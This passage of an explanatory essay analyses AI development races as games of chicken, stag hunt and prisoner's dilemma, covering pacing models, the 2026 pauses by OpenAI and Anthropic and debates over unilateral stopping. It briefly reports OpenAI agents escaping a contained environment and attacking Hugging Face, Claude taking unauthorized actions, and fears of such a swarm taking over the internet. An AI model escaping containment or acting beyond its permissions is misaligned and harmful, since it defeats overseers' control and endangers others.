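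A lead in the technology is the obvious candidate for deciding which side yields, as ownership does among animals, but the leader might go on while the laggard drops out, or the leader might wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe a convention of this kind between two firms that can each stop only once. One firm stops first, choosing the date it likes best while knowing how the other will respond. This is an equilibrium whichever firm stops first.

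Each firm would rather stop second, since the firm that goes on longer ends up with the better technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, this preference does limited harm, because neither will go past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. If news of a stop arrives late, each waits for the other to stop first, and the technology can advance past that point.

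Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can undermine an agreement to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. An agreement to stop on the same date can then hold if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With quicker news, each firm would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Stopping first and trusting the other to follow is worthwhile only if the average delay is below about 0.56.

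### Why the leader might pause while its rival catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same economists, models two firms that can slow down and speed up again at any time, and it gives a reason for the leader to be the one that waits. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is less than 1.

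As mentioned earlier, there is danger only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. Each firm's profit is

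exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β, so both firms gain if they advance together.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are so far above it that waiting would take too long, they race. When one firm is ahead, the other always races, and the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait, which may be now, later or never.

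The follower has no reason to wait. Only the leader's capability creates risk, so until the follower catches up, it can raise its profit without adding danger. Only the leader can make both firms safer by slowing down, but it loses its lead by doing so.

Whether the leader does better by keeping pace with safety than by racing depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the follower is a little behind. By the model's formulas, the leader gets 0.370 per unit of its current profit if it keeps to the safe pace and the follower does the same once it has caught up. If the follower never slows, the leader goes back to racing once they are level and gets 0.340. If both race from the start, the leader gets 0.345.

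The hazard determines which of the two profiles can be an equilibrium. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Racing together from the threshold is then worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) per unit of current profit, where r is the firms' discount rate. Keeping to the safe pace together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3.

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both keep to the safe pace | Which profile is an equilibrium |
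|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here. It is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both keeping to the safe pace. The game is a deadlock below this cutoff, because both firms earn more by racing. The public might still want a treaty, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

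The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α (1 here), is the extra growth a leader gets by racing when its rival will race anyway. Above it, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. This only works for a firm with a lead. If the two firms are level, pausing can't reduce the danger, because the rival pushes ahead regardless.

Pausing can still help a firm that is level with its rival if the rival also wants to avoid disaster, because the rival's caution protects both. The paper uses this to find a minimum payoff each firm can count on, then raises that minimum by repeating the argument with the firms' roles reversed. A very dangerous path would give the firms less than the minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium. If firms discount the future heavily enough and safety advances at more than half of full speed, the argument puts an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date.

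Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. For example, if g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second from 1 to 0.2.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold firms to the safe pace. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden inside the company for a fixed delay, and it brings in profit or creates risk only once the firm deploys it. During the delay, a firm that is supposed to keep to the safe pace could secretly race and build a lead that its rival can't undo by racing afterwards. With a hazard of 0.75 and the other numbers as in the table, the threat of a race deters cheating only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The limit is about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 if it is 0.9. Above the upper cutoff,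 firms can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal models.

The pacing profile looks a little like the one-sided outcome of chicken, because the leader holds back while its rival races. But the follower isn't racing into danger, and it slows down too once it has caught up, whereas in chicken it would carry on.

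### The front-runner and the laggard

Roussel and colleagues also model a contest in which the side that is ahead pauses and the other keeps racing. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins faces no such risk. Roussel and colleagues call pausing a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still win, so the choice is closer to one between careful and hasty development.

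The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes. The 15% is a judgement, and such surveys don't measure the extra risk from haste.

Four other quantities matter. The capability gap, Δ, is the Frontrunner's head start. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a head start counts. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

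1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is how bad a catastrophe from losing control is for both states, on the same scale.

These numbers determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. The ranges of C in the table come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, with W set to 1 and σ to 0.1. In the last column, the Frontrunner has a head start of 0.2 and therefore an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

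| World | What the states do | C when the states are level | C when the Frontrunner is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | Doesn't occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Restraint becomes easier if the loser keeps more of the benefits or if the technology is more uncertain. When the two states are level, both are sure to pause if C is above 8.9. This threshold falls to 5.9 if W is 0.7, and to 2.2 if σ is 0.2.

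In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, so racing would mostly add risk to its own victory. The Laggard races because it will probably lose otherwise, so it has less to lose by adding risk. When C is 2, racing against a paused Frontrunner raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced, because it arises only if the Laggard wins.

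This outcome is also one-sided, but the game isn't chicken. In chicken, the Laggard would pause if it expected the Frontrunner to race. Here the Laggard races and the Frontrunner pauses, each regardless of what the other does.

### Whether the model has room for chicken

Roussel and colleagues don't list chicken among their worlds, and their appendix makes it possible to check whether they have missed it. For the Frontrunner, write s for the 85% chance that a racer's AI stays under control, B for (1 − s)/σ, and q for the Laggard's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the Laggard pauses, the Frontrunner prefers to pause when C is above

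W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.

If the Laggard races, the Frontrunner prefers to pause when C is above

sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

The Laggard's two thresholds are the same, except that q becomes the Frontrunner's chance of winning.

The game is chicken only if C is below the first threshold, so that each state wants to race when its rival pauses, and above the second, so that each wants to pause when its rival races. The second threshold is lower than the first only if s × exp(B) is less than 1. In that case, 1 − exp(−B) is less than 1 − s, so the first threshold is lower than Wq − 1, which is negative. C would then have to be negative too, meaning that a catastrophe would be good for both states. The game is therefore never chicken in this model, whatever the values of W, σ and the capability gap.

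This model can't produce chicken because only the winner's choice affects the risk. Between evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, one state racing alone creates a 12.3% risk of catastrophe, and a second racer raises it only to 15%. Each racer improves its own chance of winning by 32 percentage points. Joining a race therefore offers a better trade-off between risk and advantage than starting one, whereas chicken requires the opposite. The same assumption rules out chicken in Tan's model.

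Roussel and colleagues admit that a state that loses the race might still build its own AI, adding to the danger. If a racing state always finishes its system, so that a single racer creates a 15% risk whoever wins, the game between evenly matched states can be chicken only if a joint race carries a risk above 30%. The second racer would have to add more risk than the first, which would take a lot of corner-cutting.

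A little experimental evidence suggests that the side that is behind takes the risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe development moved a participant forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development 1 step. After a round in which both had played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development. The effect is fragile, because it is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

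### What a one-sided outcome is worth

Suppose the game is chicken after all and one side yields. With the AI payoffs used earlier, where winning is worth 10, losing −2 and catastrophe −100, a joint race at a 20% risk gives the two sides a combined expected loss of 33.6. If one side yields and the other runs a 5% risk alone, the combined loss is 2.4. Yielding avoids more than 90% of the loss, though the side that yields bears all of what remains.

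The combined result depends largely on which developer remains. If that developer would run a 20% risk even on its own, the two together again lose 33.6. If one developer would run a 3% risk alone and its rival 8%, they gain 1.8 together when the more careful one goes ahead and lose 8.6 when the less careful one does.

A contest of resolve tends to favour the less careful side. A developer that isn't much afraid of catastrophe will hold out longer, and is also likely to spend less on preventing one. A developer might instead be bold because its safety work is good, but a convention of letting the more careful side go ahead would be hard to apply, because each side would claim to be the more careful one. Subversion has a similar drawback, in that the Frontrunner's caution more than triples the chance that the hastier state wins.

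Yielding can also encourage the winner to try again. In the running example, where the threshold is 10%, a side that thinks its rival is 12% likely to race will yield. If it then sees the rival back down and lowers its estimate to 6%, it will race the next time.

A side that foresees this has a reason not to yield. Suppose it believes that whoever backs down now will have to back down in every later confrontation, losing 1 each time while the other side gains 1. Suppose also that the −10 for a joint race represents a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that ends the series. If the side expects five or more later confrontations, it should race now even if its rival is certain to race, provided that racing would make the rival back down in future. The rival can reason the same way, in which case both race.

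*Falling Behind* supports part of this worry. It simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When unsafe development carried a moderate private risk, the most successful strategy was to open with unsafe development and then copy the opponent. Opening safely did best only when the risk was highest.

How much a reputation for yielding matters in AI depends on whether developers will confront each other again. Developers that release a new model every few months may face the same rivals repeatedly, and each will remember who slowed down. If one victory settles the contest for good, rivals will have no later rounds in which to exploit that reputation, but the side that yields loses more.

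### Terms for yielding

In return for yielding, a side might ask the winner to develop more slowly, admit inspectors, or share the profits and technology. The next table applies such terms to the same AI payoffs, with an initial solo risk of 5%.

| Terms | Side that goes ahead | Side that yields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | −6.9 |
| The winner cuts its risk to 1% | 8.9 | −3.0 |
| The sides split the gains equally | −1.2 | −1.2 |
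| Both terms | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Joint restraint, where neither side builds, is worth 0 to each. Sharing the gains without cutting the risk would leave both sides worse off than that, because half the prize isn't worth a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the deal also cuts the risk, both do better than under joint restraint, and yielding amounts to a joint project in which only one side does the building.

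The side that goes ahead would still refuse an equal split if it could get 4.5 without any agreement, but it might accept a smaller transfer. With the risk at 1%, it could transfer enough to leave its rival with 1.4 and still have 4.5 itself. The rival can bargain for that only if the side going ahead needs its help to get the risk down to 1%, for example because the rival has safety research to share or can prove that it has stopped.

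Firms might also take turns at risky development, with one waiting while the other proceeds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that if the firms value future profits enough, this can sometimes leave both better off than always keeping to the safe pace. It works only if the waiting firm trusts that its turn will come and the disaster does not happen first.

Trust is the main difficulty with any such deal. Once a side has stopped and fallen behind, it can do little if the winner keeps the profits or sends the inspectors home. A winner with a decisive military advantage would be especially hard to hold to its word. The threat to start racing again can enforce an agreement, as it does in the pacing profile, but only while the side that yielded could still catch up. The yielding side should therefore prefer terms that take effect at once, such as inspectors in the winner's data centres or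 shares in the winner's company, and keep its own researchers and chips until those terms are in place.

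## What happens when one developer slows first

A developer that slows before its rivals have promised anything in return has to wait and see what they do. Their response is evidence about which game they are playing. A rival in a stag hunt slows too, whereas a rival in chicken or a prisoner's dilemma presses on.

If one developer keeps racing and clearly means to continue, its rival will give way in chicken but never in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival's response when the first developer slows also helps tell the two games apart. In chicken, a rival that had been going a little slowly for fear of a collision should speed up, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it was already going as fast as it wanted to.

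### Two pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI slowed first, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune newsletter, put the pause at two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites two causes. That summer a swarm of the company's AI agents had broken out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was also early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

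About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also paused some training. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails.

A stag hunt predicts this sequence, but each company had recently had trouble with its own models and might have paused even without rivals. Suppose an observer initially considers the three games equally likely, and expects a rival to follow a pause 60% of the time in a stag hunt and 5% of the time in either of the other two. Seeing the rival follow would raise the probability of a stag hunt from 33% to 86%. If the rival also had a 40% chance of pausing because of its own incident, whatever the game, seeing it pause would raise that probability only to 47%.

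Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. When a company can start and end a pause as it likes, rivals learn little from the pause about what the company will do next month.

### The calls to slow down together

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers, including Dario Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and found it odd that AI companies would ask Washington to stop work the companies could in theory stop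 themselves. A developer can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still have good reason not to stop alone, so the last criticism isn't decisive.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for limiting the pace of AI development. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

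The first step would help other companies because evaluators inside Anthropic could later confirm whether Anthropic had kept to an agreed pace, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Amodei left the slowing to the second and third steps, which need other companies and governments, and he warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

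Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, and shares in AI companies fell that week. President Trump instead replied with a slogan about winning AI.

The executives' agreement is weak evidence of which game they are playing, because in all three games both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and saying so commits them to nothing. A company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals is in a stag hunt, although Martin thinks the companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

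### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic slowed down again at the end of the year, about nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and pace the frontier. By then the White House had produced an accord, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators, and had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

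Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, writes that it introduced a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve future ones.

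Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore a better test of how rivals respond than the August pauses were, though it reveals little about how they would respond if a developer stopped. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

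In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the time gained from the 14-day wait and from the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The table shows the median estimates. Lifland assumes that developers keep to the wait throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
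|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining gains much less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing the delay to one training run, while Lifland is estimating the delay to what the company can eventually build.

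A rival deciding how to respond should care more about Lifland's figure. If Anthropic has given up only a few days of progress, its rivals could follow without losing much ground, but they can't conclude that it would sacrifice its lead for safety. The waiting period sets Anthropic back further, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic would make that sacrifice, provided that it keeps to the waiting period.

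Rivals may also doubt that the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the delay as cover for racing. A third pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved as a sign that the slowdown required a real sacrifice. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if rivals trusted them.

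When one company slows down, it delays dangerous AI by at most the length of its lead, unless the next company slows too. If a developer is a month ahead and slows by four weeks, the next company reaches the same point at about the same time, so the world gains about four weeks. If the developer is only a week ahead, the same slowdown gains at most a week. In the extreme case the developer has no lead, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm level with its rival can't reduce the danger merely by pausing.

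*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails the same day. OpenAI had already supported rules in September, and supporting rules isn't the same as slowing down. On 1 December, Gangwar was still asking whether anyone else would follow. Rivals had little time to respond before the pretraining was due to start in January, and they knew that Anthropic could afford to speed up again. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November.

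### Whether rivals copy the leader

Amodei expects rivals to copy good behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is believable for practices that help with recruitment. A slowdown is harder to copy, because a company that slows down loses revenue or position.

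He accepts that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives more weight to this acceleration. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic leads others to race too, and that its safety standard is far too low to justify this.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but both think that rivals imitate it. In chicken, rivals would instead fall back as the leader pressed ahead. The leading American companies are still close after years of hard racing, and the main competitors haven't dropped out, which is evidence for imitation, or at least against chicken. But chicken players might behave the same way if they thought catastrophe was still remote, or if each expected another to give way soon.

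### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

In the autumn of 2026, people who worried about AI argued over whether a developer should stop even if nobody else will. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argued against a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined its supporters as people who believe that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what others do, and who have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them.

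Alexander's first choice is a global pause on AI development, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, his fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest other company lasted. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before the others caught up. He wants them to pause late so that they can do this research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. He says the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

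This reference, rather than its sources, sorts the arguments in this dispute by game. Alexander's fallback assumes two kinds of rivals. The careful companies are in something like a stag hunt with one another, because each will pause if the rest do. The others race whatever happens, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a careful company that pauses alone loses its lead to them. Chicken doesn't fit this account, because neither kind of company yields because a competitor looks determined.

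In *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) adds that a pause by the leading companies could make the trailing ones more dangerous. Companies can reduce the risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks wrong, but they need a lead to do either. He expects every company to take more risks if the trailing ones catch up, as teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model when they know they are closely matched.

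Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which things go well depend on the fallback plan. But he argues that what is right for the world needn't be right for every person or company, and he expects reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out to help both the pause and the fallback plan. He also thinks that resigning with a public warning plainly works.

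This argument depends more on what employees, voters and governments come to believe than on how rivals respond to a company's speed. A company that stopped because of the danger might persuade its rivals that the danger was greater than they had thought, which could change the game they were in. The evidence from 2026 supports this a little, because alarming events and warnings came before the leading companies called for restraint. But those companies had also seen the Hugging Face incident for themselves.

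*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them. It sets its own definition of a pause, which is much easier than negotiating a common one, and invites others to help improve it. If nobody follows, the company resumes training.

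Irving's argument doesn't depend on knowing in advance how rivals will respond, because pausing is a way to find out. He concedes that a company that makes its pause conditional must judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are really following, while considering the strategic consequences. He says companies don't tend to act on evidence like that, and he therefore disputes Alexander's assumption that a company would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one.

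Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), which he says he wrote with medium confidence, he compares the fallback with an openly nationalistic call for America to win. He finds the tone quite different but the plan "functionally" the same: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should hurry to build it first. He appeals to a principle he learnt from Alexander's earlier writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

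Buterin assumes that rivals reason the way the careful companies do. If every developer thinks it is the careful one, each has the same excuse to race and sees only that the others are racing. This mutual distrust is behind Tan's "saviour premium".

The fallback differs from plain racing in the pause at the end, so Buterin's objection gets stronger as the lead gets shorter. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for a pause. If so, the company would have raced nearly all the way to gain a few weeks of alignment research. With a six-month lead, Alexander's plan would look much less like the plan Buterin compares it to.

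In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander compared a unilateral stop to Ukraine surrendering or a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In these examples the enemy carries on or takes advantage, and staying armed doesn't by itself threaten everyone. Pace's counter-examples include that threat. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and a country stockpiles them to seize power before a worse country does. Pace asks whether a third country that already had plenty of weapons should reward or punish the country stockpiling them. But this third country is strong enough to deal with both of the others, whereas Alexander's fallback is for a world in which nobody can do that.

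### How likely rivals must be to follow

Much of the dispute depends on how likely rivals are to follow a company that stops, and on what happens to that company if they don't. One LessWrong commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. To complete the example, suppose also that Anthropic has a 50% chance of finishing first, that this falls to 40% if it pauses temporarily and nobody follows, and that the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if everyone slows together.

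| Anthropic's policy | Chance of a good outcome if nobody follows | Chance if everyone follows | How likely others must be to follow for it to beat racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 70% | – | – |
| Stop for good | 60% | 95% | 29% |
| Pause, and resume if nobody follows | 68% | 95% | 7% |

With these invented figures, someone who thought the others were 15% likely to follow should oppose a permanent stop but support Irving's temporary one. The threshold for the temporary stop is low only if the company loses little of its position by trying, notices that nobody has followed, and then goes back to work. Going back might be hard after the company has told the public that the work is too dangerous.

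The commenter gives a rival a 60% chance of success whether or not Anthropic is chasing it, which leaves out the main reason to yield in chicken, that yielding makes a crash less likely. If the rival became more careful once it had nobody to beat, and its chance of success rose above 70%, Anthropic would do better to stop permanently even if nobody else stopped. Decker expects pauses to make companies less careful. He may be right when several companies are racing, because the remaining ones would still be competing with each other.

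The figures also make the threat to resume believable, because resuming gives a better chance of a good outcome than staying stopped. In chicken, that threat would be as weak as any other threat to race.

### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that academics have run and refined since 2019 to explore how advanced AI might develop. Players, typically in four teams, act as the leaders of countries such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They sit round a table with cards and dice for four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. The game's developers also made an online version, but players tended to lose interest or start answering email.

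The game's developers found that technology firms in the game generally end up racing. The firms stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

If real companies behave as the players do, a public call for restraint is weak evidence of what a company is doing privately, which is a good reason to want embedded evaluators. In a simple game of chicken, a player that won't race can only yield. The military attacks don't fit that model, because a government that expects to lose may prefer to attack the leader.

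These exercises are weak evidence about real developers. The players lose nothing in a catastrophe, and they have only an afternoon to build trust. The cards and rules also reflect what the designers expect of AI. The game doesn't isolate the effect of slowing first. An experiment could do that by telling one firm to slow in half of the sessions and comparing how its rivals behaved. Firms that generally race could be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt with too little trust.

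### An American pause and China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to slow first, in a national version of Irving's temporary pause. Lifland argues that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, going only as fast as it needed to stay ahead while trying to slow China down.

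Amodei gives less weight to a deal with China, perhaps because he hopes an extra year or two would do a great deal for safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for many years on its own without losing its lead.

A shorter pause of three months would still use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if China kept to its old pace. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would gain only the safety research it did in the meantime. Amodei accepts losing some of the lead. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports tighter controls on chips, which would protect the lead during a slowdown.

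Whether a pause would persuade China depends on how likely an American government that meant to race would be to pause anyway. With Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt payoffs, China should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that the United States will do the same. Suppose China initially puts this chance at 5%, and that an American government that wanted restraint would certainly pause. Seeing a pause would then raise China's estimate above 11% if a government that meant to race would pause less than about 42% of the time.

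In chicken, by contrast, China would race if the pause convinced it that America would hold back. Under the AI payoffs used earlier, with a 5% risk if one country races alone and a 20% risk if both race, China would have to be about 69% sure that America would hold back. A pause that China only half believed could therefore help in a stag hunt without tempting China to race in chicken. But under those chicken payoffs, China should already have given way, because America seems so determined to race. It hasn't, perhaps because it sees the risks differently or expects America to back down.

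Lifland's fallback makes a pause safer for the United States but less convincing to China. A government that always meant to resume could pause for a few months, blame China when the talks failed, and still be ahead. A longer pause, or one that foreign inspectors could check, would be harder to fake, but the United States would lose more if China raced. Chip controls limit what China could gain by exploiting a pause, but Chinese officials might read them as a sign that the United States still intends to win.

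Keeping the lead is also risky if a government that is falling behind might use force, as some players did in the game Intelligence Rising. A pause would give China less reason to attack American data centres while it lasted, even if China used the time to catch up.
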